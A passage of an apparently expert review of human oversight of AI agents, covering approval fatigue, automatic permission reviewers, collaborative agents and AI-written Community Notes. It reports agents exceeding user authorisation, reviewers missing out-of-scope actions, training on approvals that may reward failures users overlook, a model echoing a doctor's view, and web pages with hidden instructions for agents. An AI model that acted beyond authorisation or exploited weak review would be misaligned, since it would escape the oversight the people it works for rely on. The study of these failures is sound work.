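Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can read. The developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One let an agent "run wild" on prototypes, while another approved every line of serious software because colleagues would make decisions that relied on that developer knowing how it worked. But all four shortcuts are ways of reviewing finished work, so they are unlikely to stop an agent from running a harmful command while it works.

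Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the developers' employers could afford generous use of agents. The developers were experienced programmers who used agents at least weekly, so they may have been better supervisors than most. Longer tasks might have given them more reason to watch the agent as it worked.

### One harmful prompt among 200

An invented example shows how the number of prompts affects the chance of catching a harmful one. Suppose an agent produces 200 prompts in a day, one of which would delete customer records. The user is willing to spend ten minutes on prompts in total. The chance of recognising the harmful one depends on the time t, in seconds, that the user gives it:

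chance of catching it = 1 − e^(−t/20)

The constant 20 is an assumption about how quickly this user understands a command.

| Prompts shown, including the harmful one | Seconds for each | Chance of catching it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 3 | 14% |
| 100 | 6 | 26% |
| 50 | 12 | 45% |
| 20 | 30 | 78% |

Spending 30 seconds on each of the 200 prompts would take 100 minutes, which few people would accept. Showing the user only 20 prompts would cut this to 10 minutes, but the harmful prompt must be among them. If a filter selects it with probability q, the user's chance of catching it is 0.78 × q, which is better than showing all 200 if q is above about 18%. Choosing 20 prompts at random would be worse than showing all 200, because it would include the harmful one only 10% of the time, but even a mediocre filter would help. The calculation assumes that the user spends 30 seconds on each of the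 20 prompts instead of three.

Anthropic measured how often people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

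If these rates applied to the 200 prompts, and the harmful one were equally likely to come at any point, the user would catch it 0.25 × 17% + 0.75 × 5% = 8% of the time. Even if a break after every 50 prompts fully restored the early rate of 17%, the user would still miss the harmful command about five times in six.

The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and the commands were easier to recognise as dangerous than many real ones. Anthropic also used the study to justify a change to its product. The rate for professionals working on their own systems could be quite different, but the decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the same kind of tester did worse after more prompts.

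### How oversight may wear down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that fatigue is part of a larger problem, which they sum up as "Oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goals. To judge an action properly, they need to track the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the likely consequences, but this information is scattered and changes quickly. Routine prompts encourage quick, habitual answers, and people do not easily switch to careful reasoning when an unusual one appears. Users also get less practice at the work they delegate, which, as Bainbridge argued, leaves them less able to judge it.

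Anthropic's tester study supports the first half of this argument, about attention within a session. The evidence for the second half, about lasting loss of skill, is less certain, such as the Polish colonoscopy study and people's reports about themselves. The slogan also combines two causes. The prompts probably reduce attention, but delegation probably causes the loss of skill, since a programmer who delegated everything and never looked at a prompt would also lose practice at programming. The two problems therefore need different remedies, because removing prompts may relieve fatigue but doesn't give programmers more practice.

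A feedback loop could make the problem worse if approvals are used as training data. In the 200-prompt example, a developer that counted approvals as successes would have an 86% chance of rewarding the agent for proposing to delete customer records. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this can happen without anyone intending it. It can happen whenever approval, which is easy to measure, differs from the developer's goal of correct actions that someone has examined. Training could also favour failures that users are unlikely to notice over those they would catch.

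Thumbs-up ratings probably had a similar effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, but no one knows whether approvals of agents' actions have had one. Mitchell and colleagues would accept approvals as training data only if developers checked them against an independent measure of how well people had reviewed the actions.

They propose measures for the developers of agents and for the organisations that use them.

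| Type | Measure | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interface | Commit first | The user records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Interface | Probing questions | At high-stakes moments, the screen asks what assumption an approval rests on |
| Interface | Batch review | The agent completes a logical unit of work and presents all its changes together |
| Interface | Bounded autonomy | The agent may act alone within set limits and asks only about decisions that need human judgement |
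| Both | Planted errors | The system inserts known mistakes to test whether the overseer notices them |
| Workplace | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Nobody supervises agents for too long |
| Workplace | Practice without AI | Staff regularly do the underlying work themselves |
| Workplace | Separate roles | The person who approves an action does not benefit from its approval |
| Workplace | Better incentives | Managers drop output targets that discourage careful review |

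Mitchell and colleagues have not tested these measures together, and the evidence for individual ones is uneven. Committing to a view first did not make doctors more accurate overall in either trial that compared the two orders. Planted errors look more promising as a way to measure attention, and Anthropic's study was essentially a large test of this kind. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring how people approve actions is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for performance reviews. Staff might also learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

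It is difficult to separate the roles when an ordinary programmer both wants the agent to finish and approves its actions. Mitchell and colleagues think better explanations and logs would help, but they are not enough because people have to read them with the same limited attention.

### Fewer gates and automatic review

Others respond to approval fatigue by asking people for fewer approvals. Anthropic opposes any legal requirement that humans approve every action, which it says "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping. Still, the figures above suggest that users who had to approve 200 prompts a day would catch very few harmful actions, even if the requirement satisfied a regulator.

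*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to reduce the number of approval prompts. Standing permissions reduce fatigue but gradually widen what the agent may do unsupervised. A sandbox, if configured correctly, confines the agent to a closed environment that limits what it can reach. Users can also approve a whole plan instead of each step. Risk-based screening, which interrupts only for dangerous actions, could offer both security and little fatigue. The paper described this approach as still academic in May 2026, but it has since become the normal arrangement in Claude Code.

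According to Anthropic, auto mode lets the agent take actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, without review. The agent can also make edits inside the project folder without review, because users can inspect and reverse them later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a separate model for review. This model receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

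The reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic had also given its human testers. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so adding their check would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, however, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

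The reviewer did worse on actions that were wrong only because the user had not authorised them. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, may or may not include permission to delete part of it.

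*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic reviewers of three products on actions outside the scope the user had authorised, then repeated the test with a statement of that scope.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed | Missed with a statement of scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% of 24 | 8% |
| OpenAI's Codex | 92% of 84 | 20–26% |
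| Qwen Code | 80% of 35 | 20% |

The reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions when they had the statement. Switching to stronger models from the same vendors did not reduce the misses of Codex or Qwen Code, which suggests the reviewers lacked information more than ability. The samples of actions are small, especially for Claude Code, but the results fit Anthropic's account of its misses.

This suggests that programmers could use their time better by stating the agent's limits in advance. Like Allegheny's screeners, who knew what the caller had said, programmers have information that the automatic system lacks, because they know what they want. With permission prompts, they give this information one command at a time, but with limits set in advance they give it only once. Setting such limits would be a form of what Baum and Laux call anticipatory correction. *Options, Not Clicks* applies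 a similar idea to standing permissions. When a user of its system chooses "Always Allow", the permission applies only within a specific boundary, such as certain files, instead of to everything the tool can do.

Developers seem to want something similar. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, they most often mentioned reliable work (66% of responses), but 59% of responses mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of its actions or a way to undo them. Being able to undo a mistake is particularly useful because it helps even when both the automatic reviewer and the human have missed it.

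Reducing the number of approval requests does not remove Mitchell and colleagues' concern about skill. When auto mode calls in a user after three blocked actions, the user may not have followed the session, and faces a case that the agent and its reviewer could not settle. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is sensible, but they will need enough practice to review the changes well.

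### Approval rules outside the agent

Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy of coding agents depended far more on the developer than on the type of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities such as testing and planning. Two programmers on the same team could therefore apply very different approval rules to agents working on the same customer database.

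Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose to take approval rules out of individual applications and put them in a separate component that many agents share. They compare this to databases, which used to be part of each program and later became systems of their own. The rules answer four questions, which can be applied to the script that corrects the shop's past orders:

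- When does a person need to decide? The shop might require this for any change to customers' payment records.
- Who decides? The request could go to the person responsible for the accounts instead of the programmer who started the agent.
- What can that person do? They might approve or reject the script, add information, or only monitor what happens.
- Where does the request reach them? An urgent one could arrive as a chat message and a routine one by email.

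The agent sends the component a request that contains the proposed action, the state of the task, its confidence and any constraints. The component applies the rules and can return a decision immediately if no person is needed. Otherwise it finds the right person, sends them the request and records the answer. The agent continues only once it has the answer, which it gets either by checking back or automatically.

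This design could put some of Mitchell and colleagues' measures into practice. It can send a decision to someone who gains nothing from a quick approval, and its records would show whether one person is getting too many requests. It also lets an organisation correct a bad rule once for all its agents, although the rule would affect all of them until someone noticed. Cheng and Cheng present the design without test results. The gate would work only if the shop's systems blocked the script from running without the component's approval.

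The most questionable part of the proposal is how its rules would change over time. Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the organisation may be able to automate those decisions safely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. If a tired accountant approved 50 scripts without reading them, similar scripts could then run without approval. It would be safer to relax a rule based on the results of the approved actions, such as how many later had to be undone.

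## Agents built to plan and work with their users

A programmer who answers permission prompts mostly reacts to the actions a coding agent proposes. Some researchers build agents that instead draw up a plan with the user, ask questions along the way and let the user take over parts of the work. They hope people can contribute more this way than by answering yes or no.

### The case for collaboration before autonomy

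Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, argue that developers should build agents that work with people before pursuing agents that work alone. Language models still invent facts, which a person can correct. People also give vague instructions, and an agent that can't ask what they mean has to guess. The law doesn't hold an agent accountable for harm, but it can often hold the person supervising the agent responsible.

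The argument about errors weakens as models become more reliable, and the doctors and programmers in earlier studies missed many of the errors they were supposed to catch. The argument about accountability holds only if the supervisor knows enough and has enough power to prevent harm, and isn't just there to take the blame. The argument about vague instructions seems the most durable, since even a very capable agent may not know what its user left out.

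Zou and colleagues acknowledge that researchers rarely measure how much time and effort collaboration requires of people. They also warn that language models used to simulate users often fail to reflect how much real people vary.

### People and agents in one graph

Several of the same researchers later built a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing systems. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) represents each task as a graph. Every person and agent is a node with a role, responsibilities and permissions, which determine what they can see and do. The edges between nodes determine who may question, supervise or hand work to whom. A request for approval can therefore go to a safety reviewer instead of the person who started the task.

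People can take part through three channels:

- Clarification supplies missing information, such as which account to use.
- Feedback evaluates something the agent has produced, for example by calling a draft too informal.
- Control determines whether an action goes ahead and who carries it out. "Do not send that message" is control, because it blocks an action.

When the agent uses a channel, the software sends its request to the right person, and the agent pauses until it has the answer. People can also use the channels without waiting for a request.

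Researchers can switch each channel on or off and choose from five levels of human involvement. A higher level means people do more, unlike on Parasuraman and colleagues' scale. The experiments used three levels. At level 1, the agent works alone and cannot contact anyone. At level 3, "equal partnership", all three channels are open, but the person mostly responds to the agent's requests. At level 4, the person also volunteers information, which in the experiments meant sending a prepared message at a fixed point.

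GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, simulates all of these people from a description of each person's goal, private knowledge and behaviour. Human reviewers checked 79 of the scenarios for realism and consistency, and 91% passed, but no human carried out the tasks with an agent.

### Rebooking a flight

In one task, a traveller asks an agent to move a booking to the cheapest flights a day later. The original booking is in business class, and the traveller now wants economy but doesn't say so. In the graph, the traveller's node holds this preference and the authority to approve a change, while the agent's node has the tools to look up flights and change the booking.

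| | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarification | The agent asks nothing and assumes business class | The agent asks about the cabin and flights | The agent also asks about the airport |
| Feedback | None | The traveller confirms the proposed flights | The traveller confirms the price and the dates |
| Control | The agent changes the booking without permission | The agent gets permission for the change | The agent asks permission to read the booking and again to change it |
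| Result | Wrong cabin, unauthorised change | Correct | Correct, but with 50% more turns than level 3 |

At level 3, one question about the cabin prevents the mistake. At level 4, the agent also asks for permission to read a booking that the traveller has asked it to change, which protects nobody. Enough requests like this would lead to approval fatigue.

### What participation changed

The full benchmark has 397 tasks, which Wu, Huang and colleagues adapted from existing benchmarks. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 completed them when it was the agent.

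| Type of task | Number | Alone (level 1) | With a simulated partner (level 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research proposals | 30 | 13% | 67% |
| Bargaining | 27 | 7% | 33% |
| Programming | 115 | 39% | 52% |
| Customer service for a shop | 94 | 34% | 43% |
| Customer service for a phone company | 100 | 2% | 9% |
| Customer service for an airline | 31 | 16% | 10% |

A simulated partner raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points across five models. The flight example is not typical of the airline tasks, because GPT-4.1 completed three of them with a partner and five alone, although its average score for partly completed airline tasks rose with a partner.

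The benchmark's design explains some of the overall gain. The selection process excluded tasks that an agent with the same information and tools could complete just as well alone, and in many of the remaining tasks the simulated person has a fact that the level 1 agent cannot ask for. The programming and research tasks are a fairer test because the agent has the full assignment from the start. But GPT-4.1 was the agent, the partner and the main judge in these runs, so it may have favoured its own answers.

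The agent also has to make use of its partner. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, gained almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 delivered a research proposal in 87% of cases but rarely consulted its partner, and none of its proposals met the standard.

The process had similar problems even where results improved. On programming tasks, the judge gave GPT-4.1's clarifying questions an average score of 0.99 out of 1, but found that the model acted on only about 20% of the feedback it received. Its requests for permission averaged 0.15, meaning that most concerned trivial actions.

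Thirty-five tasks include an action that requires permission. When GPT-4.1 had only the control channel, it never took such an action without permission. With only clarification or only feedback, it avoided unauthorised actions in just over half of the tasks. But this measure only checks that approval came before the action, so a partner who approved everything would also produce a perfect score.

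### A working system from Microsoft

Magentic-UI (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. A lead agent assigns work to several other agents and treats the user as another member of the team.

The lead agent first writes a plan in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps and must accept the plan before work begins. For example, if a user asks for a laptop charger and the plan is to search Amazon, the user could change that step to search the manufacturer's shop instead.

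The user can then watch the agent's browser and take control at any time, for example to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus, before letting the agent continue. The agent can also hand a step to the user, such as solving a CAPTCHA. Magentic-UI's developers instructed it to try its other agents before interrupting the user. Unlike the software that learns when to defer to a radiologist, it has no data on when an interruption is worthwhile.

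Developers label each type of action in advance by whether it needs the user's approval. Uploading a file always does, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button only sometimes has lasting effects, so a language model decides whether to ask.

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and work with files. It answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with the help of a simulated user that had a human-written plan for solving each question. The agent asked this user for help in only 10% of tasks, which suggests that a little well-timed help can improve accuracy considerably. But the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when Magentic-UI had none, so much of the improvement may have come from the user answering the question. Few real users would have such a plan.

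The team also ran 24 adversarial scenarios, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for agents. None of the attacks succeeded against the default settings. Those settings combined user approval with isolated software environments, so the result doesn't show how much the approval contributed.

Twelve real people tried the system for an hour each. They had it order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare aquarium prices at the same time. They liked shared planning because they could add their own preferences. Half of them thought the agent didn't need to ask before putting an item in a shopping basket, though several wanted to confirm payments. Their checking was uneven. One participant noticed that the agent was not taking the aquarium's prices from its official website, but decided "I'm just gonna trust it." The study did not compare the quality of results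 with and without the users, so it is better evidence of what people want from such a system than of whether their involvement improves the results.

### What the user knows and the agent doesn't

In both systems, people contribute some things that the agent cannot reliably get elsewhere.

| Contribution | Example | What a more capable agent could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private knowledge | The user lives in Washington state, which affects the aquarium's prices | Find it in the user's files, if it has access |
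| Preferences | The traveller wants economy class this time | Guess from earlier choices |
| Goals | The traveller decides to cancel the trip instead of moving it | Predict the decision, though the traveller may not have made it yet |
| Authority | The user allows a payment | Predict that the user would agree |

Better models will probably need to ask fewer questions about the first two. Goals are harder because people often work out what they want by looking at the options. Most of Magentic-UI's twelve testers changed some part of the plan while the agent was working. Authority differs from all of these because an agent that correctly predicts someone would agree still does not have their permission.

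The most useful channel depends on what is missing. Wu, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 retry tasks it had failed alone, using one channel at a time. When a fact was missing, it completed 48% of the tasks with clarification and 44% with feedback. When the task had an unstated requirement, it completed 29% with clarification and only 17% with feedback, presumably because it is better to learn such a requirement before starting work. Feedback was the most useful single channel when several people's wishes had to fit together.

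### When more human input makes results worse

The main objection to Zou and colleagues' position is that people will slow agents down or spoil their work as models improve. Vaccaro and colleagues' review supports this objection, since human-AI pairs usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person. Newer evidence from HAS-Bench is mixed.

When the simulated partner volunteered information as well as answering requests, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 52% to 64% in programming and from 67% to 70% in research. With the volunteered information, it completed 27 tasks that it had failed without it, but failed 13 that it had completed. In research, it gained eight tasks and lost seven. A language model that reviewed the 13 failures attributed seven to messages that came too early and six to redundant or distracting ones, and found no case of misleading information. Even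 accurate information can apparently hurt performance, although each task ran only once in each condition, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

Opening more channels did not reliably help either. For five of the six kinds of problem in HAS-Bench, the best single channel gave a better result than all three together, though this comparison favours the single channels because it sets the best of three results against one. When Wu, Huang and colleagues counted partly completed work, all three channels together beat each channel on its own for four of the six kinds of problem.

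HAS-Bench can't show whether people become less useful as models improve. The larger models it tested mostly gained more from a partner than the small Llama model did, the opposite of what the objection implies. But all five models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable, so they may benefit much less from advice on how to write a program.

The objection is therefore stronger where people contribute skill than where they contribute something from the table above. Even a perfect booking agent would need to learn which cabin the traveller wants. Claude Code's users, too, most often interrupted the agent to supply missing context or corrections. This supports a narrower version of Zou and colleagues' position, in which agents can still ask their users about goals and permissions but don't need help with every step.

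### Giving the model a different role

While HAS-Bench varies what the person does, *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) examines the roles that designers give to the language model. It identifies 17 roles in 113 papers on decisions that involve people and language models. A model might make a prediction, explain another system's prediction, give a second opinion, argue against the user's choice or break a decision into steps. In one role, the "implicit reasoner", the model offers considerations but withholds its answer so that people have to think for themselves.

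To test whether the model's role matters, Chappidi and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 radiology reports and asked whether each patient had a blood clot in the lungs, which half of them did. They changed the model's role but kept the reports the same. The counts below are calculated from the paper's published rates.

| GPT-4o's role | Clots found, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 50 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
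| Expert persona | 44 | 0 | 94% |
| Judge of another AI's "positive" | 47 | 2 | 95% |
| Judge of another AI's "negative" | 44 | 7 | 87% |
| Second opinion after a doctor's "positive" | 45 | 1 | 94% |
| Second opinion after a doctor's "negative" | 40 | 0 | 90% |

When the doctor's supposed opinion changed, GPT-4o changed its answer to match on six reports. In five of these, the patient had a clot that GPT-4o reported only when the doctor had supposedly found one. The model in Everett and colleagues' trial also leaned towards the doctor's view, which is another reason to withhold that view until the model has answered.

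The gap between 87% and 95% is less certain because the significance tests compared how often GPT-4o reported a clot under each role, not how often it was right. Different wording for the same role might also have changed the results.

GPT-4o could also defend either answer. For one report, it cited a small defect in an artery as a sign of a clot when asked to explain a positive prediction, but wrote that the same defect might not be enough for a diagnosis when asked to explain a negative one. A doctor who read only one of these explanations could find it convincing. The experiment shows how roles change a model's output, but no doctors took part, so it doesn't show the effect on people's decisions.

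### Why simulated users are weak evidence

Simulated users are cheap, and researchers can run them through the same task thousands of times. But two 2026 studies found that they behave differently from people. Both studies used τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose successor supplied HAS-Bench's customer-service tasks.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong, and those that rated the agent often gave it higher ratings than people did. An agent that rarely asks questions could do well with such users but badly with customers who don't know which details matter.

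*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that simulated the user changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so researchers can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount. Simulated users were also particularly poor substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a company that relied on simulations could overlook problems that mainly affect those customers.

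HAS-Bench's own checks also show how much the results depend on the simulated person. On a sample of 60 tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 15% of the time alone and between 27% and 40% of the time with a partner, depending on which of four models played the partner. All four helped, so the benefit is less likely to come from a quirk of one model. The partner's personality mattered even more on some tasks, such as bargaining, where success rates varied by 63 points among cooperative, hard-nosed and yielding negotiators. Researchers can't say how well the agent would do in practice unless they know how common each type is among real users.

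Simulated users are still useful for finding faults and comparing versions of an agent quickly. They are least informative about approval, because the simulated traveller has no money at stake and is not distracted by other work. Researchers have to test real people to find out whether they read what they authorise.

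## Volunteers who decide which AI-written notes are shown

Community Notes lets volunteers on the social network X add corrections or missing context to other people's posts. X shows a note to everyone only if volunteers who usually disagree find it helpful. Since 2025, AI systems have written many of the notes, but volunteers still decide which ones appear.

### From a proposed note to a published one

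Suppose a post claims that a photograph shows ballots dumped after this week's election, but the photograph shows empty envelopes from an earlier election. A contributor proposes a note, which must include a link to a source. If an AI writes the note, X limits it to 280 characters. Other contributors see the post and the note, and rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". They can also tick reasons for their rating, such as that the note cites good sources or that it isn't needed.

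X displays the note below the post if enough people with different views find it helpful. Otherwise the note stays hidden, because raters have either rejected it or not yet decided. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's team, reports that a note effectively needs at least ten ratings to appear and five to be rejected. Its status can change for two weeks and then locks.

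Volunteers can take as long as they like over a note, but the post keeps spreading in the meantime. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, cites an average of 26 hours between a post and its published note. Notes still help once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell 46% after X attached one.

### Two notes with the same approval

A simple majority would let the larger political side publish whatever it liked. X's main scoring model instead tries to separate a note's helpfulness from its appeal to one side. It codes the three possible ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one as

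predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general average, i_u is the rater term, which is higher for people who rate most notes generously, and i_n is the note's helpfulness score. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's viewpoint, f_n, which raises the prediction when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they differ. The software infers these viewpoints from patterns in past ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that the inferred viewpoints closely match political ideology, with negative values on the left and positive ones on the right.

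A note appears only if its note term is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. In the invented example below, the general average is 0.3, every rater term is zero, and each rater has a viewpoint of −1 or +1.

| | Note A | Note B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 90 out of 90 | 50 out of 50 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 0 out of 10 | 40 out of 50 |
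| Overall approval | 90% | 90% |
| Note term | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Note viewpoint | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Predicted rating from the left | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1 |
| Predicted rating from the right | 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Published | No | Yes |

Both notes have 90% approval, but the model attributes much of Note A's support to the raters' politics.

The example leaves out a penalty that keeps the note term low until enough ratings arrive. Laprevotte calculates that it works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero:

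note term = r × k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings and r is the average amount by which they exceed what the rest of the formula predicts. With an r of 0.6, Note B's note term would be only 0.32 after ten ratings and would need 18 ratings to reach 0.40. The penalty guards against publishing a note because of a few lucky or coordinated ratings, but it also holds back good notes that few people see. X has since added other scoring models, one of which can publish notes with fewer ratings.

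### A group in the loop

By Baum and Laux's definition, the volunteers are in the loop as a group, because no note can appear without their ratings, but no individual volunteer is in the loop, because the others can publish a note without that person's rating. If nobody rates a note, it stays hidden and the misleading post stays uncorrected.

Unlike Colorado's child-protection teams or the radiologists at MASAI's consensus meetings, the raters judge separately, and a formula works out whether they agree. X publishes the formula and the ratings, so outsiders can check how the group reached a decision, which is seldom possible with a meeting, but nobody has to answer for that decision.

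A volunteer's rating, unlike a chatbot rater's score, helps decide whether the item being rated is shown. The rating may have little effect, and it has less if it could be predicted from the volunteer's politics.

A determined individual can still have too much influence. In Laprevotte's tests of X's system, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted.

### The proposal to let AI write

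*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. The researchers, several of whom worked on Community Notes at X, argued that people trust a note because of who evaluates it rather than who drafts it. All notes would enter the same pool, and the same formula would determine which ones appear.

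The ratings would also train the AI writers, through what Li and colleagues call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model predicts how different types of people would rate a draft. The software then calculates the note term those ratings would produce, and training makes the AI writers more likely to produce drafts with a high predicted note term. Note B would therefore receive a higher reward than Note A, even though their average approval is the same.

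Li and colleagues named four risks and suggested research that might reduce them.

| Risk | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- |
| The AI learns to write notes that are persuasive but inaccurate | One AI criticises a note and another defends it, to help raters judge |
| Human writers lose interest | AI tools help people research and draft their own notes |
| Notes all take on the same bland, inoffensive style | Training also rewards new approaches |
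| Raters get too many notes | Software groups near-identical notes, or reuses approved notes on similar posts |

Reusing notes could save a lot of work, but volunteers who approved a note on one post have not agreed that another post needs it. Li and colleagues suggest that people might rate separately how well a note matches each new post.

X announced on 1 July 2025 that AI systems could propose notes, and The Week (2025) reported that people would still have the final say. The first AI writer joined that September. A new AI writer has to pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes, which test for broken links, abuse and opinionated language. After that, its daily limit depends mainly on its hit rate:

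hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes counted

A writer with 15 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 80 undecided ones has a hit rate of 10% and may publish up to 50 notes a day. At a hit rate of 20%, the limit is 500. The same ratings determine whether a note appears and how many notes its writer can publish later. Baum and Laux would call the first synchronous correction and the second asynchronous correction.

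### How much AI writes, and how fast

AI writers took over much of the note writing within a year. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes. Its figures imply that AI wrote about 14% of visible notes. The news site Indicator reported that eight AI writers produced 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

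Much of the AI's output added to what people wrote. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes published per day grew by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a published note had no proposed note from a human, while 30% had none from an AI. Miller and colleagues think people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. People may also have missed the post, or given up writing because the AI usually writes a note first. Indicator reported that the number of active human writers fell by 8.4% in 2025, though AI can't explain the whole decline because AI-written notes only began that September.

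The evidence on how quickly notes are proposed varies by writer. In a field test by Li and Bakker, on posts that received both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's note. X makes posts available to AI writers only after some sign that users doubt them, and meeting that threshold used to cause a significant delay. X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, uses a much larger stream of posts, some only minutes old. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post in June 2026, it was first 60% of the time.

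The R Street Institute found that, once written, AI notes waited a median of 6.0 hours for a verdict, compared with 6.3 hours for human notes. AI can therefore get a note written sooner, but the note still waits about as long for people to judge it.

### Whether AI notes are more helpful

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) also compared AI and human notes. Its results agree with the R Street Institute's, but Li and Bakker's seem to suggest the opposite.

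| Study | AI notes published | Human notes published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R Street Institute, all posts | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues, all posts | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker, posts chosen by their AI | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The first two comparisons are probably biased in AI's favor. People can write about any post, including obscure ones few raters see, whereas AI writers get posts that users have already questioned and lose their quota if they choose badly. Li and Bakker's comparison avoids much of this problem, but their AI usually wrote later, so its notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes.

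Li and Bakker therefore examined the individual ratings as well. Their AI wrote 1,614 notes over three months. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using ratings from 42,521 people. In their model, the AI notes' advantage on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 among centrist and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. When they recalculated scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still did slightly better, with an average note term of 0.21 compared with 0.18 for the human notes.

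Raters praised the AI's sources more often than those of human writers, and called its notes biased less often. But when raters had reservations about a note, they called it unnecessary 37% of the time if the AI wrote it and 26% of the time if a person did. The AI often took jokes, satire or personal opinions literally and corrected them. A rater who understands the joke can reject such a note even if its facts are all correct.

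These studies provide less evidence about accuracy. Critical raters marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often. Li and Bakker also found that the AI cited somewhat more reliable sources, which averaged 3.5 out of 5 for factual reporting compared with 3.2 for sources in human notes, although many links had no rating. Good sources make a note easier to check, but the note may still misrepresent them. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but that study appeared before AI writers joined.

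### When volunteers also help to write

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which its language model, Grok, drafts a note and revises it using volunteers' suggestions. De and colleagues examined 19,146 versions of these notes. A note's last version usually scored higher than its first, so the suggestions seem to have helped. Grok adopted about 38% of criticisms of sources but only 1% of suggestions that expressed a moral or personal judgement.

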